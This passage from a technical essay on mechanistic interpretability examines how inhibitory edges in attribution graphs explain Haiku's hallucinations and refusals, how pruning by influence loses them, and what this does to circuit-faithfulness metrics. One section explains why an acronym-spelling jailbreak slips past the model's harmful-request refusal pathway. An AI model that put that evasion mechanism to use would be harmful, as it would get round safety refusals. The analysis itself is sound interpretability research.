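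The Batson graph resembles the Batkin graph. "Can't answer" features promote the apology, and they receive input from the Assistant features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are active. Turning those features up had a graded effect in the two completions that Lindsey and colleagues show. At +5×, Haiku stated that Batson was a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At +15×, both the unknown-name and the "can't answer" groups were inactive, and Haiku described Batson as an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a nonexistent work on ethical decision-making in business.

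For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features are active, though weakly compared with the Jordan prompt, and they inhibit both the unknown-name and the "can't answer" features. The researchers turned them down to see whether the refusal would come back:

| Known-answer features (Karpathy prompt) | Levels of the unknown-name and "can't answer" groups |
|---|---|
| unchanged | both at 16% or less |
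| −5× | 63% and 32% |
| −10× | 80% and 57%, and Haiku declines |

This is good evidence that the inhibition contributes to the false answer, because the model made the mistake on its own and the two groups rise in step with the size of the change. The refusal at −10× is odd, however. Haiku asks for more context about which papers the user means, and adds that Karpathy has written many influential ones, instead of saying it doesn't know the answer.

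The known-answer group is at 16% or less for Karpathy and at 28% for the invented Batkin, assuming the paper's two figures use the same scale, as they appear to. Yet Haiku answers the Karpathy question and declines the Batkin one, the opposite of what we would expect if the level of this group alone determined whether it answers. Perhaps features for Karpathy also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly, as the Michael Jordan features do, or perhaps a question about papers excites the "can't answer" features less than a question about sport. Either way, a monitor that used only the known-answer features to flag hallucinations would get these two prompts wrong.

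### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

The usual explanation of the Karpathy error is that Haiku recognised the name but lacked the answer, though accounts of the study differ on what exactly it lacked. Anthropic says that in such misfires the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Trenton Bricken, a co-author of the study, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that the "I don't know" circuit depends only on the person's name. In Bricken's account, Karpathy is famous enough to turn the circuit off, and Haiku then has to make something up because it has no information about any of Karpathy's papers.

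Haiku evidently had information about Karpathy's field, since the paper it wrongly attributed to him was a landmark in deep learning. It also had some information about his papers. Lindsey and colleagues print one completion in which Haiku first names the ImageNet paper, then retracts this because others were its main authors, and offers "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did write. So timing explains at least part of the failure. Haiku selects between "I apologize" and "One notable paper" at the first token, several tokens before it needs a title. Once the wrong title is in the text, Haiku can use both the name and the title to produce later tokens, which makes the mismatch easier to detect.

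At least two separate computations are involved, one that estimates whether the question is answerable and one that retrieves the answer. Both succeed for Jordan, but for Karpathy the model estimates that it can answer and the retrieval then goes wrong, at least on the first attempt. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the estimate reflects some deeper access to what the model knows or is a guess based on how familiar the name is. They lean towards a guess for the Karpathy error, but note that the known-answer features seem quite general and respond to more than familiar names.

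The Karpathy and Batson prompts can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities because they differ only in the name. A researcher could instead keep the name and change the question, asking Haiku which field Karpathy works in and then asking for something obscure about him, and compare the "can't answer" features on the two prompts. If the features are equally inactive on both, Bricken's account is right and the circuit responds to the name alone. If they are more active on the obscure question, the circuit also responds to something about the question.

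The study also examines only one hallucination of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the misfire explains at least some hallucinations, and a model could produce others without this inhibition. For instance, a model that has learned a wrong answer well would not be expected to decline the question.

### Refusing a harmful request

Haiku's refusals of harmful requests also start with "I", but a different mechanism produces them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone.

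In the graph for this refusal, the words for cleaning and for the two chemicals excite features for the danger of mixing the chemicals. Those features excite a group for harmful requests, which excites a group for refusal. The refusal group then promotes "I". The general Human/Assistant features also contribute, but they are active on ordinary requests too, which Haiku doesn't refuse. This default-off pathway needs specific evidence of harm to activate.

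Experiments support this account. When the researchers turned down the features for the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, the rest of the chain weakened and Haiku wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the change did not apply to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply. When they turned down the harmful-request features instead, Haiku no longer refused immediately, but it still had the information about the danger and wrote something closer to a public safety announcement.

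The same arrangement appears beyond this prompt. In the prompt-independent weights, Lindsey and colleagues found features for assassination, blackmail and criminals feeding into a general harmful-request feature. They also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Transcoders they had trained only on ordinary text, without conversations, contained very few refusal features. They hypothesize that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general category of harmful requests.

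The jailbreak described earlier, in which Haiku spells out "BOMB" from the initials of other words, shows what happens when the excitation is missing. Two features related to harmful requests were active on "BOMB", but only at about 30% and 10% of their levels for the plain question "How do I make a bomb?", and Haiku did not stop. The researchers then turned up a feature for making a bomb at that token, to ten times the activation it reached later in the same reply. This excited the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Turning up more general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely outcome, and raised its probability to at most 6%. The pathway therefore needs some sign that the user wants to make the thing, beyond the topic itself.

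The defaults of the feature groups are as follows.

| Features | Class of contexts | Default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | Human/Assistant conversations (clearest for questions about people) | on | features for a familiar person, and known-answer and known-entity features, inhibit them |
| Unknown name | conversations that mention a name | on | known-answer and known-entity features inhibit them |
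| Known answer, known entity | questions to the Assistant | off, or weakly active | features for a familiar person or thing excite them |
| Harmful request, refusal | Human/Assistant conversations | off | features for a specific harm excite them |

The two errors therefore have opposite causes. Haiku invents a paper because inhibition has suppressed features that should have stayed active, and it begins to give dangerous instructions because nothing has excited features that should have become active. A graph of the bad output may not distinguish these causes. Lindsey and colleagues' graph of the jailbreak, for example, showed how Haiku produced its words but not why it failed to refuse.

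The harmful-request circuit does contain some inhibition. On the bleach prompt, the Assistant and refusal features inhibit another group of features that promotes warning the user. When the researchers turned down the Human/Assistant features, Haiku gave an immediate warning instead of its usual apology. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favoured the standard apology so strongly that it suppresses a warning that would have been just as appropriate. The experiment supports the inhibition as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the Assistant features from that of the refusal features, because turning down the Assistant features also weakens the refusal features.

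## How pruning by influence treats inhibition

Nearly all the inhibitory edges people see in attribution graphs have survived pruning. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about 90% of nodes and leaves roughly one edge in 500. Their algorithm ranks edges by size and ignores sign, so it does not target inhibitory edges. Inhibition is more likely to be lost through a variant of the algorithm that sets negative edges to zero, or through the low weight the algorithm gives to unlikely outputs.

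### From edges to influence

Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output in five steps.

1. Write the edges as a matrix with one row per target. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the edge from $s$ to $t$.
2. Replace every entry with its absolute value.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1. Call the result $A$.
4. Add up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes:

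$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

5. Take the rows of $B$ that belong to output nodes and average them, weighting each row by the probability $p_o$ of its output:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{o} p_o\, B_{o,s}$$

Steps 2 and 3 turn a target's inputs into shares. The example feature from the first section receives 5 from a prompt token, 3 from one feature, −4 from another and 0.5 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 12.5, so the shares are 40%, 24%, 32% and 4%. The inhibiting feature ranks second, ahead of the excitatory feature at 24%.

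In step 4, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and $B$ holds the total strength of all paths from one node to another. We can picture this as a random walk backwards through the graph, starting at an output chosen according to the outputs' probabilities. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, with probabilities equal to the shares in that node's row. It ends at a prompt token or an error node, since these have no inputs. A node's influence is proportional to the chance that the walk passes through it.

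The infinite series converges because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so every path has a limited length. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* confirms this on a toy transcoder with 8 layers and 306 active nodes, where every term from $A^8$ onwards is exactly zero.

An active feature's positive inputs must outweigh its negative ones, so in a transcoder without bias terms, inhibition always makes up less than half of an active feature's row. Output nodes have no such limit, because a logit can be negative.

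Step 5 of the published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output weights from the right, but the weights have to multiply $B$ from the left, as in the formula above. With the paper's indexing, multiplying from the right selects edges that leave the output nodes. There are no such edges, so an implementation that follows the pseudocode would give every node an influence of zero.

### Cutting nodes and edges

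The software sorts the nodes by influence and keeps those at the top of the list until they account for about 80% of the total. It then recomputes the shares and the influence scores on the smaller graph and gives each remaining edge a score:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{t,s} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

For an edge into an output node, the output's probability replaces the target's influence. The software ranks the edges by this score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up about 98% of the total.

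The 80% is a share of a total that counts long paths several times, since a path through five nodes adds to the influence of all five. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable, and that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence lost.

The edge cut scores each edge separately, so it can remove many weak edges that together have a strong effect. Suppose a feature receives +4 from a few exciting sources and −0.05 from each of forty inhibiting features. Together the forty subtract 2, half of what the exciting sources supply. But each has a share of only 0.8%, and if the target's influence is 0.03, each edge scores 0.00025. All forty could easily fall in the bottom 2%.

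A reader can detect missing inhibition by adding up the edges. In the full graph, a feature's incoming edges add up to its activation. If the edges left after pruning add up to +4 and the feature's activation is 2, the removed edges must have added up to −2 (including any bias term). The reader can't tell from the sum which sources are missing, but can tell that the drawn graph leaves out a lot of inhibition at that node.

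How much the node threshold matters is clear from one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts, which they pruned at four settings:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to the default removes 181 of the 236 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. A threshold of 0.9 looks like a good compromise for someone interested in inhibition, because it recovers most of the lost completeness and leaves 137 nodes, few enough to inspect one by one. However, these figures come from a single prompt, and longer prompts produce larger graphs.

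### What completeness and replacement scores measure

Completeness is one of two scores that measure how much of a graph consists of features and prompt tokens, as opposed to error nodes. For each node, take the share of its input that comes from error nodes, $e_t$. The completeness score is the average of $1 - e_t$ over all nodes, weighted by their influence (for an output node, by its probability). The replacement score, which the first section introduced, is stricter because it counts only paths that start at a prompt token:

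$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t \text{influence}(t)} \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of errors}}$$

The replacement score is the chance that the backward walk ends at a prompt token. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

The replacement and completeness scores can differ a lot. In the example from the first section, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the per-layer graph had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. Path length probably explains the gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If a walk has a 0.80 chance of avoiding error nodes at each of 2.3 steps, its chance of avoiding them throughout is about 0.60. With 0.78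 and 3.7 steps, it is about 0.40. Both are close to the measured replacement scores.

Neither score accounts for sign. Suppose a feature receives +6 from one feature, −1 from another and −3 from an error node. The error node's share is 30%, so 70% of the input is explained. If the error node supplied +3 instead, the figure would still be 70%. But something the transcoder missed lowers the feature's input from 5 to 2 in the first case and raises it from 5 to 8 in the second. A graph with a completeness of 0.9 could therefore be missing a little of everything, or most of the inhibition and very little else.

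The scores also depend on how the software handles negative edges. If it sets them to zero, the error node's −3 disappears and the feature in the first case appears 100% explained. Completeness scores from the two versions of the algorithm are therefore not comparable, and anyone reporting a score should specify which version they used.

### Absolute values, zeros or signs

Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode takes absolute values in step 2, but their text also allows clamping, which sets negative edges to zero. A third option is to keep the signs. Two small invented graphs are enough to compare the three options.

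In the first graph, a feature S gives an input of 1 to each of two features, P and Q. P raises the output's logit by 1 and Q lowers it by 1.

In the second graph, a feature C lowers the logit of the answer, and a feature K inhibits C. C receives +3 from a prompt token and −1 from K, so it is active at 2, assuming its threshold is lower. The answer receives +6 from a feature F and −2 from C, for a total of 4. Without K, C would be active at 3 and lower the answer's logit by 3, leaving a total of 3. K therefore contributes +1 to the answer, a quarter of its logit.

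The table gives each feature's true contribution and its influence under four treatments. The last two keep signs, but one divides each row by the target's net input and the other divides by the sum of absolute values, as the standard algorithm does.

| Feature | True contribution | Absolute values | Clamped | Signed, net input | Signed, absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
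| P | +1 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined | +0.5 |
| Q | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | −0.5 |
| F | +6 | 0.75 | 1 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| C | −2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| K | +1 | 0.06 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.06 |

With absolute values, S has an influence of 1, the highest possible, although turning it off would leave the logit unchanged. A high influence score is therefore evidence that a node is involved, but not that it supports the output. Confusing the two is easy to catch here because P and Q can both appear in the drawn graph, and a reader who sees their signed edges can work out that their effects cancel.

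K's influence, by contrast, is too low. K supplies a quarter of the answer's logit but has an influence of only 0.06, because the absolute sums in the denominators include inputs that cancel one another. In a large graph, a feature like K would rank well below its real importance and might be pruned.

Clamping is worse for both graphs. In the first, Q disappears and S keeps its influence of 1, all of it now through P. The reader sees that S excites P, which raises the output, and sees nothing that contradicts this. In the second graph, C and K both disappear. Losing C may be acceptable, since a clamped graph is meant to contain only what supports the answer, but K does support the answer and is removed because both edges on its path are negative.

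The Michael Jordan features lower the "can't answer" features by three routes, each of which contains a negative edge. Clamping would therefore set the strength of all three routes to zero, even if an analyst added the silenced features to the graph by hand.

### Why signed shares can fail

Dividing by the net input gives the right answer for the second graph. K gets +0.25, which is its share of the logit, and C gets −0.5. For the first graph, the shares are undefined because the output's net input is 1 − 1 = 0.

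Inputs that nearly cancel are almost as bad. If a node receives +10 and −9.9, its net input is 0.1 and the shares are +100 and −99. Every path through that node becomes about a hundred times stronger, and a path through two such nodes can become ten thousand times stronger. The ranking then reflects where cancellation is closest. If the second input were −10.1, the net input would be −0.1 and both signs would flip, giving the source that pushes the node up a share of −100.

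JumpReLU gives features some protection against near-zero net input, since an active feature's net input must exceed its threshold. Logits have no threshold, so the difference between two logits can be arbitrarily close to zero. This happens when the model gives two tokens nearly equal probability, which is often when a researcher most wants to explain its output.

Deleting the absolute-value line from the pseudocode makes things worse. The next lines replace any row sum below 0.00000001 with that number, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for absolute values, but with signed values it replaces every negative sum, and the division then multiplies that row's entries by 100 million.

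Signed scores also don't work well with a cumulative cutoff. In the second graph, F's score alone is 150% of the answer's logit and the other nodes bring the total back down, so "the nodes that make up 80%" has no clear meaning.

The last column of the table avoids these problems. It keeps the signs but divides by the sum of absolute values, so no share can exceed 1 in size. It still underrates K, for the same reason as the standard algorithm. Computing it alongside ordinary influence separates support from opposition. For a single output, let $U$ be a node's unsigned influence and $V$ its signed influence. The paths that raise the output have strength $(U+V)/2$, and those that lower it have strength $(U-V)/2$. For S, $U$ is 1 and $V$ is 0, so both strengths are 0.5. For K, $U$ and $V$ are both 0.06, so all of its influence is support. The user can then prune by $U$ and label each surviving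 node with both strengths.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to choose which transcoder features to edit when changing a fact that a model has learned. Its method section applies the formula for $B$, $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, to attribution scores that can be negative. It includes no absolute-value step and doesn't otherwise specify how to treat signs. The method then sorts the sources of each target from the highest score to the lowest and discards everything after a cumulative cut. If the code follows these formulas, the strongest inhibitors are at the bottom of the list and are discarded first. The edit could then miss a feature that suppresses the old fact's competitors.

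### Outputs the model is unlikely to produce

Step 5 weights each output by its probability. This makes sense for explaining what the model is about to write, but it undercounts features whose main effect is to rule something out.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to word X and 2% to a rival, Y. Feature G's only effect is to lower Y's logit by 3, and the absolute values of Y's other inputs add up to 2. G's share of Y's row is 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%, so its influence is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. Feature H supplies only 5% of the input to X, but its influence is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, almost four times as much.

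Yet G has a large effect on the output. Turning it off would raise Y's logit by 3, which multiplies Y's odds by about 20. Y's probability would rise from 2% to 29%, and X's would fall from 90% to 65%.

The more strongly a feature inhibits a rival, the less likely the feature is to survive pruning. If G lowered Y's logit by 5 instead of 3, Y's probability would be about 0.3%, and G's influence would fall from 0.012 to 0.002. In the extreme case, the rival drops out of the graph, as the second section described. Under circuit-tracer's usual rule, a graph for the Michael Batkin question would leave out every sport and have "I" as its only output node.

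This bias affects only the inhibition of unlikely outputs. When "Austin" is the leading candidate, the late features that make it less likely have edges to a high-probability output, so those edges get full weight.

The best remedy is to trace back from the difference between two logits, an option that Hanna and colleagues built into circuit-tracer. If X minus Y is the only target, its weight scales every score equally and cannot affect the ranking. G's edge to this target is +3, because lowering Y increases X's lead. The edge now counts as support, and even clamping would not remove it. The basketball features in the Michael Jordan example benefit in the same way, since their positive edge to "basketball" and their negative edge to "football" combine into one larger positive edge. Inhibitory edges between features further back in the graph are still negative, so clamping could remove them.

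*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how practical it is to use a logit difference as the attribution target outside short test prompts. It explains a model's mistakes by tracing the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a right one, and it keeps positive and negative contributions separate. The method works on whole hidden states, without transcoders, so it is a precedent for the choice of target but provides little evidence about pruning features.

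Finding a suitable pair of tokens was the hard part. Tan and colleagues required that swapping in the right token at the point of the error put the model back on a correct path, and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. Between 17% and 41% of the failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark. A rival token is usually easier to find for a short factual prompt, since the next most likely answer is often good enough. For a long, open-ended reply, there may be no single token that represents the alternative.

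### Signs in the drawn graph

The published pseudocode discards the signs of the edges, although ranking by absolute value doesn't require this. The last step of the edge cut multiplies the matrix of unsigned shares by a mask of the edges to keep, and returns the result. A program that followed it exactly would draw every inhibitory edge as a positive one. Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams include negative edges, such as those from the basketball features to "football", so their software evidently restores the signs. A new implementation can keep the signs by applying the mask to the original signed matrix.

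According to Hanna and colleagues, attribution in circuit-tracer returns the full matrix of direct effects, and the library prunes only when it prepares files for display. The signed values therefore exist even if the display omits them. The command-line option `--graph_output_path` saves the unpruned graph, where anyone relying on an edge's sign can check it.

On the package's page for version 0.5.0, Hanna and colleagues list the current defaults as 0.8 for the node threshold and 0.98 for the edge threshold, the same as in the original paper. The library also limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes, as Hanna and Ameisen did for their Qwen-3 graphs. They explain that the software periodically recalculates influence while it builds the graph and traces back only from the highest-ranking features.

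This limit amounts to an earlier round of pruning, based on the same unsigned, probability-weighted influence. A feature that falls outside it never gets its incoming edges computed, and setting both thresholds to 1 afterwards won't restore them. The limit may not matter on a short prompt, but the number of active features grows with prompt length. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 32-token prompt would already exceed 7,500.

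Published graphs don't all use the default thresholds. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used an edge threshold below the default in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, and pruned the graphs in one figure at 50%. The table lists settings from several sources.

| Source | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Limit on nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.98 | none stated |
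| circuit-tracer 0.5.0, defaults | 0.8 | 0.98 | 7,500 features |
| circuit-tracer paper, example code | 0.8 | 0.95 | none stated |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.8 | 0.98 | 7,500 features |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.95 | none stated |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2 (2B) and Qwen-3 (8B) | 0.8 | 0.98 | 8,192 nodes |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 8,192 nodes |

A threshold of 0.95 discards 5% of the total edge score instead of the 2% discarded at 0.98, which can remove many more edges because the lowest-ranked edges are the most numerous. If one paper's graph has an inhibitory edge and another's does not, the thresholds are worth comparing before the models.

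### Settings to choose and to report

When the question is about inhibition, these choices make a graph more informative than the defaults do:

- **Target.** Trace back from the difference between the answer and a named rival. If there is no obvious rival, use a single output token, so that probability weighting has no effect on the ranking.
- **Signs.** Rank by absolute value and draw the original signed edges. Avoid clamping.
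- **Thresholds.** Start with 0.9 for nodes and 0.99 for edges, then repeat with the defaults. An inhibitory edge that appears only at the looser setting may still be real, but readers should know that it is one of the weaker ones.
- **Limit on features.** Compare the number of active features with the limit, and raise the limit if memory allows.
- **Totals at the important nodes.** For each feature whose inhibition matters to the argument, add up its positive and its negative inputs separately, before and after pruning. This reveals weak inhibition from many sources, which the edge cut tends to remove.

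A published graph should come with all of these settings, the software version, the name of the transcoder set, and the completeness score, with a note on whether the score was computed from absolute or clamped edges. The unpruned graph file is the most useful thing to include, because readers can then apply different thresholds and look up the sign of any edge. That file still omits silenced features, so changing the threshold can't restore them.

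## What is lost when inhibitory edges are hidden

Some programs compute inhibitory edges and then set them to zero, and some authors leave them out of figures. The remaining edges then no longer add up to each feature's activation. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives +6 from excitatory sources and −4 from an inhibitory one, giving it an activation of 2. A reader who sees only the +6 would expect the feature to stay active after losing a source worth +3, but its input would fall to −1 and it would become inactive. They would also have no reason to try turning off the inhibitory source, which would triple the feature's activation.

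### Why the other answer lost

A graph with only positive edges can show what promoted the chosen answer, but not what suppressed other answers. In the Michael Jordan example, it would include the edge from the basketball features to "basketball" but omit their inhibitory edge to "football".

The loss matters more when the model makes a mistake. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes the prompt in a text stream and the picture in an image stream, and attention carries information between them. Each attribution graph in the paper explains the input to one feature, not a whole picture.

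When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one. On this and two similar prompts, it produced the requested colour in only 16.7% of images. In the graph for a feature that is active on red regions, features for the words "stop sign" have positive edges and features for "white" have negative ones, but the positive edges outweigh the negative. If the negative edges were hidden, a reader would wrongly conclude that "white" had no effect on the red feature.

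Even the full graph is incomplete. After pruning, features account for 46% of the input to the average image-stream target and error nodes for 30%, so some inhibition may be in the error nodes.

### Turning a dog into a cat

Mazur and colleagues also found a possible case of one concept inhibiting another. In the graph for an image-stream cat feature, one text-stream feature had many negative outgoing edges and was most active on the word "dog". They called it a suppressor and hypothesised that it inhibits cat features when the prompt asks for a dog.

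They tested this on 12 scenes, each with a dog prompt and a cat prompt, and generated three images per prompt in each condition. They multiplied the activations of the chosen features by a negative number, as in the Haiku experiments. Three annotators labelled the images without knowing the condition, and each image received the majority label.

| Prompt | Change | Outcome in 36 images |
|---|---|---|
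| Cat | cat features, −60× | cat disappears in 89% |
| Dog | suppressor, −60× | cat appears in none |
| Dog | dog features, −60× | dog disappears in 81%, cat appears in 3% |
| Dog | dog features, −20×, and suppressor, −30× | cat appears in 36% |

A positive-only graph would have been enough to design the dog-features experiment, but it would not have shown the suppressor. Changing both the dog features and the suppressor produced a cat in 13 images instead of one, so the negative edges led to a more effective intervention.

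The result is weaker as evidence that the suppressor normally prevents cats from appearing. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the joint condition differs from the dog-features condition in strength as well as in the suppressor. The experiment lacks a condition with only the dog features at −20×. That condition might produce some cats, because a moderate change can make FLUX draw a related object. In another of their experiments, turning the baseball bat features down to −15× replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of images, and the replacement could be a ball.

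The experiment also has no condition that pairs the dog features with an unrelated text feature at −30×. The researchers did run this kind of control in a study of reflections, where turning down two features ranked as unimportant in the graph left all 85 images unchanged.

The bigger problem is probably the negative multiplier, which reverses and amplifies the suppressor's effect rather than just removing it. If the suppressor normally contributes −0.1 to a cat feature, multiplying its activation by −30 makes the contribution +3. Setting the activation to zero would test the inhibition alone. The experiment shows that the negative edges point to a useful place to intervene, but it doesn't show how much the suppressor matters without intervention.

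### Circuits that outperform their model

Hiding the edges that work against an answer can also make a part of the model look better than the whole model. The best measurements of this effect come from research on circuits whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs instead of transcoder features. Researchers score each edge by its estimated effect on the right answer, keep the highest-ranked edges, and replace the values on all the others with values from a contrasting prompt.

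Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to the full model $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the contrasting prompt's answer, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

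Suppose five edges make additive contributions of +3, +2, +2, +1 and −4 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits chosen in two ways.

| Edges kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

Signed ranking keeps the four positive edges, which together give twice the model's actual preference for the right answer because the inhibitory edge is missing. Ranking by magnitude errs in the opposite direction because it selects the −4 edge first.

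The benchmark has two measures based on how faithfulness changes with circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that match the model closely. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*).

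*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures on private test data. The figures below are for EAP-IG-inputs, one of the strongest scoring methods. In the name task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

| Model and task | CPR (signed ranking) | CMD (ranking by magnitude) |
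|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), names | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), names | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B), names | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), multiple choice | 1.64 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.00 |

For Gemma 2 on the names task, circuits chosen by signed score have an average faithfulness of 3.2, so their average distance from 1 is at least 2.2. When the same scores are ranked by magnitude, that distance is 0.04. The effect depends on the task and is absent for Llama on arithmetic.

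The two measures can also disagree about which method is best. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, a method that scores whole nodes had the highest CPR in the shared task's table, 1.87. Its CMD in the original benchmark was 0.33, much worse than the best method's 0.09. Mueller and colleagues consider CPR valid for finding the components that encourage a behaviour and CMD valid for explaining the full algorithm. A figure that shows only positive edges is likewise suited to finding those components but misleading as an explanation of the full algorithm.

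### How many negative edges to keep

Ranking by magnitude can include too many negative edges, as the five-edge example shows. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a flaw in CMD, because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to the circuit early and score worse as a result.

Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise that reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and fills the rest by magnitude. On GPT-2's name task, this improved the CMD on validation data from 0.041 to 0.022, but the CMD got worse in three of the six combinations of model and task, even though the researchers chose the share separately for each. On the public test set, where they combined the rule with a better search algorithm, the CMD improved by at most 5% in four of six cases and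 worsened by about 15% for Gemma 2 on names. These results justify some control over the balance between positive and negative edges, but they don't support removing negative edges altogether.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the signs of some edges are unstable. When they recomputed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2's name task and 6.5% in Qwen's multiple-choice task were positive in some samples and negative in others. Discarding edges with uncertain scores raised the CPR in all six validation cases but made the CMD worse in four of them. For Qwen on names, the CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. At least some of the discarded edges were evidently needed to match the model.

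### Inhibition that supports the right answer

In this research, a negative score means an edge hurts the right answer. An inhibitory edge in an attribution graph can help the right answer if it suppresses a node that works against that answer. Selecting by signed score would keep such an edge, but clamping would delete it.

The name task has a good example. Attention heads called name movers copy a name from the sentence to the output. Others, called S-inhibition heads, stop them from copying the subject, "John", and so help the model to answer "Mary". Their function is inhibitory, but their effect on the right answer is positive. (GPT-2 also has negative name movers, which do work against the right answer.)

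Selection can also lose the S-inhibition heads because each has a small effect alone. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) studied this in GPT-2 Small in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They used edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates every edge's effect from gradients, and ranked the estimates by absolute value, so sign played no part. When they used this method alone to remove about 94% of edges, it failed to recover all the S-inhibition heads.

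Their hybrid method sets a very loose threshold for the fast step, then trains a mask over the surviving edges to decide which to keep. It preserved four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer). Its agreement with the hand-mapped circuit was 0.759, compared with 0.698 for the fast method alone and 0.772 for mask training alone. It was faster than mask training, taking 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921.

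This result comes from one task on one small model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune the loose threshold, but it is a reason to start with a loose threshold when looking for inhibition. A looser threshold would not reveal these heads in most attribution graphs, because they work by changing where the name movers attend, which most attribution graphs hold fixed.

### Classifiers built on pruned graphs

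When a program processes the graph instead of a person, nobody may notice that the signs are missing. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders, used circuit-tracer to make a graph at the last token of each step, and pruned each graph to keep about 80% of total influence. The classifier received summary statistics of the pruned graph.

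The classifier detected wrong steps better than methods that used only the model's outputs or hidden states. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, against 0.76 for the best alternative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.70 against 0.63.

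The statistics include the sum, mean and standard deviation of the edge weights, but no count or total of negative edges. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the weights keep their signs. If they do, a graph with +10 of excitation and −8 of inhibition has the same sum as one with +2 of excitation and no inhibition, and only the standard deviation might distinguish them. If they don't, the first graph has a sum of 18, the same as a graph with 18 of excitation and no inhibition. Most of the other inputs, such as the number of features and the density of the graph, do not depend on sign.

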